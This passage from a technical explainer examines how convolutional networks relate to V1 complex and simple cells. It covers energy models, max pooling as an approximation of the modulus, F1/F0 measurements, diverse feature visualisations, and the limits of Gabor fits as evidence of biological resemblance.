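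Models of real complex cells often use rectified sums too. Carandini (2006) illustrates a 1978 model by Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst that rectifies the outputs of four receptive fields, with phases 90 degrees apart, and adds them. Quaia and Krauzlis (2024), in *Object recognition in primates*, simulated complex cells in the same way and considered this more biologically realistic than the energy model. A network without squaring is therefore not necessarily less like the cortex.

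### Pooling over positions

For a long grating, moving a filter has the same effect as changing its phase. A shift of $d$ pixels across the bars changes the phase by $360fd$ degrees, where $f$ is the frequency in cycles per pixel. Four copies of one filter, spaced a quarter of a cycle apart, therefore give the same responses as four filters at one position with phases 90 degrees apart. A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions, so later layers can get several phases from a single filter.

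Pooling over positions also extends the range over which a unit responds to an isolated edge. The energy model stops responding once the edge leaves the envelope that its two filters share, while a unit that pools over positions responds wherever any copy of its filter covers the edge. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell pools in this way, collecting the outputs of simple cells at slightly different positions.

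Hansard and Horaud (2020), in *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell*, object that Hubel and Wiesel's scheme is too general, since nothing in it limits which positions, orientations and frequencies the cell combines. They also find the energy model hard to extend to curved edges and other two-dimensional features. Their alternative takes the largest absolute response of a first Gaussian derivative over a range of nearby positions. It estimates those responses from filters that all sit at the centre:

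$$G_1(x-t)\;\approx\;\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{(-t)^k}{k!}\,G_{k+1}(x)$$

Here $G_k$ is the $k$th derivative of a Gaussian and $t$ is the shift. So a few odd and even filters at one position, much like those in the energy model, can replace a row of shifted edge detectors if the shifts are small.

Networks usually pool with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a feature map. The toy filter for vertical edges shows what this can't do. The largest of its rectified responses is 3 for an edge that is dark on the left and 0 for the reverse, so max pooling has produced tolerance for position but none for polarity. Adding the output of the opposite-sign filter gives 3 in both cases. (A filter with more bars would respond weakly to the wrong polarity, through its flanks.)

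### The complex Gabor units of InceptionV1

Olah's group describes "complex Gabor" units in InceptionV1's second layer. These units detect edges at one angle but are relatively insensitive to an edge's exact position and to which side is dark. Each receives excitation from several first-layer Gabor filters at similar angles, including filters of opposite sign, which the group considers the most important.

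A second-layer unit has only one weight for each first-layer filter, so it can't pool over positions itself. But InceptionV1 has a max-pooling step between the two layers, with windows of three by three outputs. Since the first layer has a stride of two, neighbouring outputs are two pixels apart in the image. The table shows the result when a unit adds the max-pooled outputs of one opposite-sign pair, for upright gratings of two frequencies.

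| Phase of the grating | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 cycles per pixel | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.25 cycles per pixel | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |

At 0.125 cycles per pixel, neighbouring positions differ in phase by 90 degrees. Max pooling then supplies the missing phases, so the response never falls below half its maximum, even though the unit has no quadrature pair. At 0.25 cycles per pixel, neighbouring positions differ by 180 degrees. Pooling then adds only phases that the opposite-sign filter already provides, so the response still falls to zero.

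The connections are therefore good evidence that complex Gabor units tolerate polarity reversals. Max pooling also gives them some tolerance to shifts in position. Whether they are phase-invariant in the energy model's sense depends on the frequency of their stripes and on whether their other inputs add intermediate phases. Olah's group relied mainly on the connections and images that excite the units. A more direct test would present each unit's preferred grating at, say, 16 phases and plot the unit's responses.

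Complex Gabor units also tolerate some change in orientation, unlike the energy model, which is exactly as selective for orientation as its two filters.

### When max pooling approximates the modulus

Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, worked out in general when max pooling can stand in for the energy model. They add an imaginary part to each real filter, which turns it into a quadrature pair written as one complex filter. At any position, the complex filter's output has a modulus $R$ and a phase $\eta$. If the envelope is wide, moving $h$ pixels across the bars changes the phase but hardly changes the modulus, so the real filter's output there is about

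$$R\cos(\eta+2\pi f h)$$

Max pooling picks the largest of these values. If one of the positions in the window falls on a peak of the cosine, the result is $R$, as if the network had computed the modulus.

The window has to span a full cycle of the stripes so that it is sure to contain a peak, but it also has to be much smaller than the envelope, or $R$ will change within it. A filter with only one or two visible bars can't satisfy both requirements.

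The window also contains only a few positions, so it can miss the peak. Place the phases of all the positions around a circle and let $\omega_i$ be the gaps between neighbouring phases, in radians. If every value of $\eta$ is equally likely, the average squared error, relative to $R^2$, is

$$\frac32+\frac1{4\pi}\sum_i\left(\sin\omega_i-8\sin\frac{\omega_i}{2}\right)$$

For vertical stripes, all three rows of a window contain the same three phases. The table gives the error for several frequencies at the strides used in AlexNet and ResNet.

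| Phase step between neighbouring outputs | Frequency at stride 4 (AlexNet) | Frequency at stride 2 (ResNet) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.031 | 0.063 | 60% |
| 90° | 0.063 | 0.125 | 12% |
| 120° | 0.083 | 0.167 | 5% |
| 180° | 0.125 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 360° | 0.25 | 0.5 | 150% |

In the last row, every position in the window has the same phase, so pooling has no effect. (The error can exceed 100 per cent because it includes negative outputs, which the ReLU would remove.) Very wide stripes are also a problem, because the window covers too little of a cycle.

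Orientation matters because tilted stripes have different phases in each row. If the stripes lean about 18 degrees from upright and the phase changes by 120 degrees from one output to the next horizontally, it changes by 40 degrees vertically. The nine positions then have nine evenly spaced phases, and the error drops from 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

Leterme and colleagues tested the theory on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a fixed set of wavelet filters, which resemble Gabor functions and cover the whole range of frequencies and orientations. Max pooling differed from the modulus at about the predicted frequencies. Moving the image by one pixel also changed the pooled outputs most at those frequencies, except for filters whose stripes ran parallel to the shift. The same shift barely changed the modulus at any frequency.

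Learned filters meet the theory's conditions less well. The theory requires all of a filter's energy (its squared Fourier amplitudes) to lie within a small range of frequencies. On average, 67 per cent of the energy did so for the 26 Gabor-like filters in a version of AlexNet with 64 first-layer filters, and 76 per cent for 22 of the 64 filters in ResNet-34. The error bound for filters of limited width also relies on a conjecture that the paper doesn't prove. Max pooling over a learned filter's output therefore probably approximates the modulus less closely than the table suggests.

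### Putting the modulus into a network

In a later paper, Leterme and colleagues replaced max pooling with the modulus in the Gabor-like part of the first layer. They first trained networks with wavelet filters in place of some learned ones, keeping max pooling, and then trained versions that computed the modulus for those filters instead. Each cell of the table gives the error rate, followed by how often a small shift of the image changes the predicted class, relative to ordinary AlexNet for ImageNet and ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

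| Network and images | Ordinary network | Wavelets, max pooling | Wavelets, modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 45.3%; 100 | 44.9%; 101 | 44.3%; 88 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 27.6%; 78 | 27.4%; 77 | 27.2%; 73 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 14.9%; 100 | 14.2%; 92 | 13.8%; 89 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 15.2%; 100 | 14.5%; 99 | 12.9%; 93 |

The last two columns are the useful comparison because both use the same kind of wavelet filters. Switching from max pooling to the modulus made predictions more stable in all four networks, by 13 per cent in AlexNet. If max pooling already computed the modulus, the switch should have made almost no difference, so max pooling evidently differs from the modulus enough to affect the network's answers. The similar error rates are weaker evidence because the later layers could adapt during training.

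The modulus can improve accuracy as well as stability. In an AlexNet with wavelets that also used Zhang's blurring, switching to the modulus lowered the error from 44.3 to 43.3 per cent but made predictions less stable, with the relative figure rising from 63 to 69. Leterme and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to fine detail that blurring would have removed.

### The F1/F0 ratio

Physiologists measure phase invariance by drifting a grating across a cell's receptive field, so that the grating's phase advances steadily. F0 is the cell's mean response, and F1 is the size of the part of the response that rises and falls once per cycle. By convention, a cell is complex if F1/F0 is below 1. The same measurement works on a network unit shown gratings at evenly spaced phases. The table gives the results for the four models from earlier and adds F2, the part that rises and falls twice per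 cycle.

| Model | F1/F0 | F2/F0 | Lowest response as a share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rectified filter | 1.57 | 0.67 | 0% |
| Two filters of opposite sign | 0 | 0.67 | 0% |
| Four filters, 90° apart | 0 | 0 | 71% |
| Energy model | 0 | 0 | 100% |

F1/F0 can't distinguish the opposite-sign pair from the energy model. The pair's response falls to zero twice in every cycle, but that variation appears in F2, not F1. A low F1/F0 in a complex Gabor unit would therefore confirm only that the unit tolerates a reversal of polarity. Publishing the full response curve, or at least F2, would make it possible to tell the two apart.

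Even a moderately low F1/F0 ratio doesn't guarantee that polarity has little effect on a unit's response. If a unit adds two opposite-sign filters with unequal weights, the ratio stays below 1 until one weight is about 4.5 times the other.

Recorded cells form two clusters on F1/F0, which physiologists took as evidence for two distinct types of cell. Mechler and Ringach warned in 2002 that the clusters might come from the threshold a cell must reach before it fires. The phase sensitivity of the voltage inside cells could vary continuously from cell to cell, and the threshold would then push the F1/F0 values of their firing rates towards the two extremes. Later recordings by Priebe and colleagues supported this explanation.

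In a network, the constant added before the ReLU acts as a threshold. Suppose a unit's weighted sum varies with phase as $1+0.5\cos\varphi$ and the constant is −0.8. The ReLU then receives $0.2+0.5\cos\varphi$ and sets the negative part to zero, which gives an F1/F0 of 1.37. If quadrupling the contrast quadruples the weighted sum, the ReLU receives $3.2+2\cos\varphi$, which is never negative, and the ratio falls to 0.63. The unit has changed from simple to complex without any change in its weights. Henry and Hawken found that most complex V1 cells remained complex as contrast fell, though cells of both types changed class near the lowest contrast that produced a response. Reports of the ratio for network units should therefore give the contrast, and preferably the whole distribution of ratios instead of a count of each type.

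Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014), in *Response of the SFA units with respect to phase and orientation*, also measured the ratio for 50 artificial units that had learned by slow feature analysis, a method that looks for outputs that change slowly as the input changes. The ratio was below 1 for 45 of them. These units can have negative outputs, which can bring the mean close to zero and inflate the ratio, so the researchers also calculated it after rectifying the responses. They caution against expecting the proportion of complex units to match that in the cortex.

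### Why one best image is not enough

A common way to find out what a unit detects is to start with random noise and adjust the image until the unit responds as strongly as possible. For a simple cell, this produces a Gabor patch at the cell's preferred phase. It also produces a Gabor patch for a complex cell, because any single image must have some phase, and the image doesn't show that the cell would respond almost as strongly to other phases.

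Repeating the search for a unit's best image may not reveal that the unit tolerates changes in phase. With a perfect energy model, searches from different starting images would end at different phases. But most realistic units respond slightly better to one phase than to others, and repeated searches tend to end at that phase. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on a simulated complex cell that pooled several simple cells. The cell's response stayed above 80 per cent of the maximum at every phase, yet four of six searches arrived at the same best image.

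Their solution is to search for several images at once and reward them for being different. For images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the search maximises

$$\sum_i y(x_i)+\alpha\sum_i\log P(x_i)+\lambda\,\min_{i\ne j}\,d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the unit's response, $P$ measures how much an image looks like a natural one, and $d$ is the distance between two images, measured by the responses of the layer below. The constant $\lambda$ sets the reward for diversity. Cadena and colleagues used the largest $\lambda$ that kept the average response above 80 per cent of the maximum for the simulated cell and 90 per cent for real networks.

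The formula uses the smallest distance between any two images because the average can be large even when only two images are distinct, as when three of six images share one phase and the other three share the opposite phase. Maximising the smallest distance spreads the phases evenly, 60 degrees apart. On the simulated complex cell, the method recovered the full range of phases.

### VGG-19 and ResNet-50

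Cadena and colleagues applied the method to early layers of VGG-19, though not to the first, where every unit is just a filter and a ReLU. In the fifth convolutional layer, all 256 units tolerated more variation than units in a copy of the network with random weights, so training had produced invariances that the architecture alone did not. Adding the reward for diversity increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of between 2 and 100, while the average response fell by no more than 10 per cent.

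Cadena and colleagues then tested for phase invariance with a texture twice as wide as the image patch a unit receives. They optimised the texture so that crops from all over it would excite the unit as much as possible. A phase-invariant unit should respond strongly to every crop. Unlike F1/F0, this test separates all four models. On a plain grating, the average response over all crops would be 100 per cent of the maximum for the energy model, 90 per cent for the four rectified phases, 64 per cent for an opposite-sign pair and 32 per cent for a single rectified filter.

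Some VGG-19 units passed the test, but they weren't necessarily like complex cells. One responded to a dark grid on a brighter background regardless of the position or orientation of its lines, whereas a complex cell is selective for orientation.

A second test averaged pairs of the diverse images and measured the response to the result. Averaging two gratings that differ only in phase gives a grating with a phase in between. The energy model therefore responds fully once the contrast is restored, unless the two phases are opposite and the gratings cancel. Many VGG-19 units that failed the texture test passed this one. They responded to a shape in a fixed place, such as a circle in the lower half of the patch, even when parts of its outline shifted slightly. Cadena and colleagues suggest that such units combine several energy models at different positions.

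A complex cell should score high on both tests. In VGG-19, however, units that scored high on one tended to score low on the other, most clearly around the fifth layer. So VGG-19 has both phase invariance and something like quadrature pairs, but many units have only one of the two.

In ResNet-50, by contrast, almost none of the early units were phase-invariant, although many tolerated local changes in shape. Both networks were trained on ImageNet and had similar accuracy, so good object recognition doesn't require phase-invariant units in the early layers. The cause of the difference is unclear from this comparison because the networks differ in filter size, pooling and skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers.

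### Networks without max pooling

VGG-19 (2014) and ResNet-50 (2015) already differ so much that neither is a safe guide to newer designs. Standard vision transformers and ConvNeXt have no max pooling after the first layer, so a phase-tolerant unit in these networks has to combine different phases through its weights.

These newer networks may be better at imitating the energy model in another respect. They usually replace the ReLU by a smoother function called GELU, which multiplies its input $x$ by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than $x$. Adding the outputs for two opposite inputs gives

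$$\text{GELU}(x)+\text{GELU}(-x)=x\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;x^2$$

When a response is weak, summing the GELU outputs of two opposite-sign filters gives roughly its square, up to a constant factor. Two such pairs in quadrature therefore approximate the energy model. For gratings that produce responses of up to 1, the sum of the four outputs stays within about 4 per cent of its midpoint as the grating's phase changes, compared with 17 per cent for ReLUs. For much stronger responses, GELU behaves like a ReLU and the advantage disappears.

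This shows only that the architecture allows something close to an energy model, which uses fewer filters than some V1 cells seem to need. It does not show whether training produces such a model, but the texture test could help to determine that for any network that takes images as input.

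## Does a good fit show that a network resembles the visual cortex?

A good fit describes one filter, but a claim that a network resembles V1 compares a whole layer with a population of cells. Researchers usually make this comparison by fitting Gabor functions to both the filters and the cells' receptive fields, then plotting the fitted shapes together. The result depends on which filters and cells they include and on how well the classical models describe V1. For many cells, those models leave out a lot.

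### Two numbers for a shape

The width of a network's filter is in pixels, while the width of a cell's receptive field is in degrees of visual angle. Multiplying the fitted widths by the fitted frequency removes the units:

$$n_x=\sigma_x f,\qquad n_y=\sigma_y f$$

A filter 2 pixels wide with a frequency of 0.125 cycles per pixel has an $n_x$ of 0.25. So does a cell 0.1 degrees wide with a frequency of 2.5 cycles per degree. The envelope has mostly faded two widths from its centre, so the pattern shows roughly $8n_x$ bars, each about $8n_y$ times as long as it is wide. Blobs and short edges therefore lie near the origin of the plot, and patterns with several long bars lie far from it.

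*Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (Ringach, 2002) provides the usual biological data. Gabor functions described its macaque simple cells well, and the cells lay close to a single curve in the plot of $n_x$ and $n_y$. At larger values, $n_y$ was usually greater than $n_x$. Ringach also found that sharply tuned cells tended to have odd fields. Neither $n_x$ nor $n_y$ includes the phase, so the plot doesn't show this tendency, and a layer of purely even filters could match the curve perfectly.

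Part of the curve may come from the calculation, since $n_x$ and $n_y$ both contain the frequency. If $\sigma_x$, $\sigma_y$ and $f$ varied independently and equally on a logarithmic scale, the logarithms of $n_x$ and $n_y$ would still correlate at 0.5. In practice, wider fields tend to have lower frequencies, which weakens the effect. An error in the frequency also moves a point along a line through the origin. For example, the two nearly identical narrow filters from earlier, with frequencies of 0.05 and 0.10, would differ by a factor of two on both axes. The ratio $n_y/n_x$ is safer because the frequency cancels.

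### LGN-CNN

Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019), in *LGN-CNN*, used this plot to test a network with an extra stage modelled on the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between retina and cortex. The extra stage was a single 7×7 filter placed before the usual first layer. They trained the network to classify greyscale photographs, and the filter developed a centre and an opposing surround, much like the receptive fields of LGN cells. It correlated at 0.95 with a standard formula for such fields, the negative of the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

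They then compared the next layer's 11×11 filters with the first layer of a network that lacked the extra stage.

| | Ordinary network | LGN-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with fitted Gabor functions | 0.716 | 0.935 |
| Approximate variance missed | 49% | 13% |
| Typical shape | Envelope longer across the bars | Envelope longer along the bars, as in macaques |

The two columns measure different things, so they do not show that LGN-CNN is much more like V1, even though the ordinary network's filters fit poorly and have the wrong proportions. Bertoni and colleagues fitted the ordinary network's filters directly, but convolved the LGN-CNN filters with the centre-surround filter first. This smooths out irregularities and would probably improve the fit to almost any filter, including random noise. It also spreads an 11-pixel pattern over as many as 17 pixels, which allows longer bars.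 A fair comparison would convolve the ordinary network's filters with the same centre-surround filter before fitting them.

There is a reason to combine the LGN-CNN filters, since two linear filters in a row act like one. But LGN-CNN has a ReLU between them, and for any output $z$ of the first filter,

$$\max(0,z)=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|$$

The combined filter describes only the $z$ part. The $|z|$ part is the same for both polarities, and no single linear filter can describe it.

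The comparison of proportions is also informal. Bertoni and colleagues drew a line through the points near the origin and a second line through the rest, then compared the slopes with those for the macaque cells. They did not test whether the distributions differed.

### Filter size and the choice of cells

A small filter can't produce large values of $n_x$ or $n_y$. To hold almost the whole pattern, it has to be about four envelope widths across, which gives these limits:

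| Filter | Largest envelope width | Largest $n_x$ or $n_y$ at 0.25 cycles per pixel | At 0.5 cycles per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.75 pixels | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 7×7 | 1.75 pixels | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 11×11 | 2.75 pixels | 0.69 | 1.38 |

A fit can return an envelope wider than the filter, but the weights then contain little information about where the pattern would have ended. If the plot for a layer of 3×3 filters has no points far from the origin, the designer's choice of filter size is enough to explain their absence.

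The choice of cells also affects the plot. Nguyen and colleagues made the same plot for area 17, which is the cat's V1, and the neighbouring area 18. The smallest values lay near the line where $n_x$ and $n_y$ are equal, the middle ones mostly had $n_y$ smaller than $n_x$, and the largest were scattered. When they removed the cells that behaved most like complex cells, the plot looked more like Ringach's.

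Most of Jones and Palmer's cells had a larger $n_y$ than $n_x$, unlike those of Nguyen and colleagues, although both samples came from area 17 of the cat. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the stimuli may explain the difference, since they used photographs and Jones and Palmer used sparse noise. The ordinary network's proportions are unlike those of Ringach's macaque cells, but they may be closer to those of Nguyen's cat cells.

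The spiking network of Zylberberg and colleagues covered the macaque range, and a very different network came close. Xiong and colleagues trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns which image patches are probable, and penalised it for learning similar filters. After they discarded the poor fits, the filters' shapes and length-to-width ratios were close to those of Ringach's cells. They do not regard the network as a full model of V1. A match in the plot is therefore weak evidence that a network learned its filters as the brain does, though a mismatch can still count against it.

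### More filters than the energy model has

So far, the comparison has assumed that one Gabor function describes a cell. The classical models allow one filter for a simple cell and two for a complex cell. Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal elements of macaque V1 receptive fields*, used a method that does not fix the number of filters in advance. They recorded the responses of macaque V1 cells to random bars and analysed the mean and covariance of the stimuli associated with spikes.

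The energy model illustrates how this works. Suppose the stimuli are Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 along every possible filter, and the probability of a spike is proportional to $u^2+v^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are the outputs of a quadrature pair. The average stimulus before a spike is blank, because every pattern is as effective as its negative. But among those stimuli, the variance along the first filter is

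$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[u^2(u^2+v^2)]}{\mathbb{E}[u^2+v^2]}=\frac{3+1}{2}=2$$

The variance along the second filter also doubles. If a third filter suppresses the cell, so that its output $w$ multiplies the spike probability by $e^{-w^2/2}$, the variance along that filter falls to one half. Patterns that don't affect the cell keep a variance of 1. Counting the independent directions with unusually high or low variance therefore gives the number of filters.

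Rust and colleagues found that both simple and complex cells needed more filters than the standard models provide, and that some of the additional filters were suppressive. Across several studies using related methods, the number of filters per cell has ranged from one to more than a dozen.

The number of filters found for a cell depends on how much data the researchers have. In their supplement, Rust and colleagues plot the number of filters found against the number of spikes for three cells. For one cell, they had 143,000 spikes and stimuli with 512 dimensions. Even if no filter affected the cell, chance would spread the measured variances from about 0.88 to 1.12. With only 10,000 spikes, the spread would be from about 0.60 to 1.50, and a filter that changed the variance by a fifth would probably go unnoticed. A cell that seems to have two filters may therefore have more that a longer recording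 would reveal.

These filters also extend over time. Their 512 dimensions are 32 bars in each of 16 successive frames, so an additional filter might describe motion or the timing of a response. A filter for still photographs cannot describe either. The study is good evidence that V1 cells do more than the energy model allows, but it does not show how much the model would miss for still images.

### A well-described filter in a poorly described cell

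The cat recordings show more directly how fitting a filter differs from predicting a cell's responses. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a small network to each cell's responses to photographs. The network applies one learned filter at many positions, passes each output $z$ through the function below, and adds the results with Gaussian weights centred on the receptive field. A final step turns the sum into a firing rate.

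$$G(z)=\begin{cases}z & \text{if } z>0\\ \alpha z & \text{if } z\le 0\end{cases}$$

If $\alpha=1$, everything before the final step is linear and the model describes a simple cell. If $\alpha=0$, the function is a ReLU and the model pools simple cells, as Hubel and Wiesel proposed for complex cells. Negative values of $\alpha$ bring the model closer to the energy model. The filter could take any shape during training, and the researchers fitted a Gabor function to it only afterwards.

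Their two main examples gave very different results. The first four rows of the table are theirs, and the last two are estimates explained below.

| | Complex-type cell | Simple-type cell |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | −0.12 | 0.8 |
| Variance in the receptive field missed by the Gabor function | 4% | 9% |
| Variance in the average response explained by the whole model | 15.1% | 61.3% |
| Variance in the average of 19 trials predicted by the remaining trial | 3.1% | 59.4% |
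| Estimated limit for a perfect model | 55% | 97% |
| Estimated share of that limit reached | 27% | 63% |

The Gabor function fits the complex-type cell's receptive field better than the simple-type cell's, but the model predicts the complex-type cell much worse.

Noise is part of the reason. The same photographs produced very different responses from one trial to the next, and no model can predict those differences. To estimate how much they matter, let $r$ be the variance of the noise in one trial divided by the variance that the images cause. If the noise is independent from trial to trial, then for the complex-type cell

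$$\frac{1}{(1+r)(1+r/19)}=0.031$$

which gives $r\approx16$. In an average of 20 trials, the images then account for $1/(1+r/20)$, or about 55 per cent, of the variance. Even a perfect model could not be expected to explain more than this, but 15.1 per cent is still only about a quarter of it. So noise explains much of the low score, though by no means all of it.

(Nguyen and colleagues correct for noise in a different way, which treats the average of 19 trials as free of noise. For a cell this unreliable, that would give a corrected score of about 51 per cent under the same assumptions, which is too generous.)

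The model also does more with the filter than the fitted Gabor function describes. For $\alpha=-0.12$,

$$G(z)=0.44z+0.56|z|$$

The fitted receptive field summarises the $0.44z$ part of the response. The larger $|z|$ part depends on the small filter at each position. Gabor functions fit those small filters substantially worse than they fit the receptive field, which the Gaussian weighting had smoothed, much as the extra convolution smoothed the LGN-CNN filters.

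The simple-type cell's receptive field has a centre and a surround and is relatively unoriented, but a Gabor function still accounts for 91 per cent of its variance. A good Gabor fit therefore doesn't guarantee that a receptive field has stripes.

Most of the other cells showed a similar gap. The median Gabor fit left about 7 per cent of the variance unexplained in area 17 and 9 per cent in area 18. After Nguyen and colleagues' noise correction, the models explained on average only 47 per cent of the variance in the responses in area 17 and 54 per cent in area 18. The fits also exclude the least predictable cells. The researchers isolated 271 cells, accepted 168 for the main analysis, and fitted Gabor functions only to the 151 whose models explained more than 10 per cent of the variance.

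A model with a single filter misses several effects seen in the visual cortex, including the suppression of a cell by stimuli around its receptive field. Knowing the filter more precisely would not help, because the model lacks the steps that produce these effects.

### Which models predict cells better?

Classical and network models are easiest to compare when researchers test them on the same cells. Nguyen and colleagues made this comparison by fixing $\alpha$ at 1, which reduces their network to the classical simple-cell model. The two versions performed similarly for simple-type cells, but the version with an adjustable $\alpha$ was significantly better for 35 complex-type cells. This is fairly weak evidence against the classical theory, since the better model is itself close to Hubel and Wiesel's account of complex cells.

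Larger networks can learn features that the classical models do not contain. Ecker, Sinz and colleagues (2018), in *A Rotation-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Network Model of Primary Visual Cortex*, trained one network to predict the responses of 6,005 neurons in a mouse's V1 to photographs. It used the same learned features at eight orientations, so neurons that detected the same pattern at different angles could share a feature. Sixteen features were enough for the whole population. When the network learned its features without a fifth of the neurons, it still predicted the responses of those neurons almost as well as the rest.

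| Model | Average correlation with the neurons' mean responses |
|---|---|
| Shared features at eight orientations | 0.47 |
| Ordinary convolutional networks | 0.39–0.42 |

Ecker and colleagues grouped the neurons by their strongest feature. They then took 16 typical neurons from each group and searched for the image that would most excite each one. They name four groups as examples of the textbook Gabor shape. In six other groups, the images had a centre and a surround, and the surround was often a crescent on one side only. A bank of Gabor filters would therefore leave out some of the most common patterns in this mouse's V1.

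The images are less direct evidence than measured receptive fields. The search favoured smooth images, so it could have missed a preference for fine stripes, and a single best image cannot show how much the image can change before the neuron's response weakens. Findings in mice also may not apply to macaques, although Ecker and colleagues cite recordings in which about half the neurons in monkey V1 preferred complex patterns, such as corners and curves, to straight lines.

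The researchers describe earlier work as showing that convolutional networks predict V1 much more accurately than classical models, but they did not test a Gabor bank on their own neurons. The table therefore shows the benefit of sharing features across orientations, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a Gabor bank would lose. Even the best correlation, 0.47, corresponds to only about 22 per cent of the variance. Some of the rest is noise, and the researchers had not excluded neurons that responded poorly to images.

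### Goodness of fit as a measure of plausibility

Some researchers use goodness of fit to measure how biological a network is. In *Inhibition benefits neural system identification*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) fitted a Gaussian, a difference of Gaussians and a Gabor function to each first-layer filter. They used the highest of the three R² values as a proxy for biological plausibility.

Their networks predicted the responses of mouse V1 neurons to photographs, using 161 neurons from one mouse and 91 from another. The first layer had 48 filters of 9×9 pixels in each of two colour channels. To imitate inhibition between neighbouring neurons, they took each rectified feature map $C$, made a blurred copy $S$, and combined the two in one of these ways:

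$$\text{subtraction: } C-\alpha S \qquad\qquad \text{division, at the start of training: } \frac{C}{S+10}$$

The network learned the constants during training. The table compares the two operations and batch normalisation with a baseline that had none of them. The last column covers cross-orientation inhibition, in which a neuron responds less to its preferred pattern when a second pattern is laid over it at right angles.

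| Added operation | Prediction of responses | Highest R² of the filters | Simulated neurons with cross-orientation inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Slightly better | Higher | Fewer, but not significantly |
| Division | No significant difference | Higher | More |
| Batch normalisation | Better | Similar | More |

Both inhibitory operations also produced more simulated neurons with surround suppression, a weaker response when a pattern extends beyond the receptive field.

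There is a reasonable case for using goodness of fit as a proxy for resemblance to the visual cortex. Cells in the retina and V1 have centre-surround and oriented fields, while most of the baseline's filters looked like noise. Allowing three functions avoids penalising a filter for being a blob instead of a Gabor function. The main comparison used the same neurons and images for every network, so differences between networks are more informative than one network's score alone.

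But R² does not consistently rise with the other measures in the table. Batch normalisation made the network better at predicting real neurons and increased cross-orientation inhibition, yet left the filters as noisy as before. Subtraction made the filters cleaner but, if anything, reduced cross-orientation inhibition. If a higher R² meant a more realistic network in general, these measures should have improved together more often.

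Any smooth, simple pattern also scores well. A layer of 96 identical blobs would get a perfect score. The Gaussian adds little to the set, because a Gabor function with a frequency of zero is already a Gaussian. If the two envelopes are equally adjustable, a Gaussian can fit better only when the search for the Gabor parameters fails. Deng and colleagues tuned the weight penalties separately for each network, and a stronger penalty could suppress noise in the filters even if inhibition had no effect.

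The evidence for Gabor filters is unclear. Deng and colleagues write that the inhibitory networks had better fits than the baseline for the Gaussian and the difference of Gaussians, but not for the Gabor function. They then write that division gave good fits for all three functions and can help a network learn Gabor-like filters.

A high score would not distinguish biological networks from others, since image classifiers and ICA also learn oriented filters, with few or none of V1's constraints. Some real cells would not get high scores. The crescent-shaped fields in Ecker's mouse data match none of the three functions exactly, and the fitting routine of Zylberberg and colleagues failed for more than half of their macaque fields. By this proxy, a network that learned those irregular fields accurately would count as less plausible than one that learned neat Gabor functions instead.

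A better target would be the range of scores that real neurons get. Researchers could estimate receptive fields from recorded neurons and from the network's simulated responses, using the same stimuli and similar noise, then fit the same functions to both. If the neurons' R² values ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, a network with the same range would resemble them more closely than one whose filters all scored 0.99.
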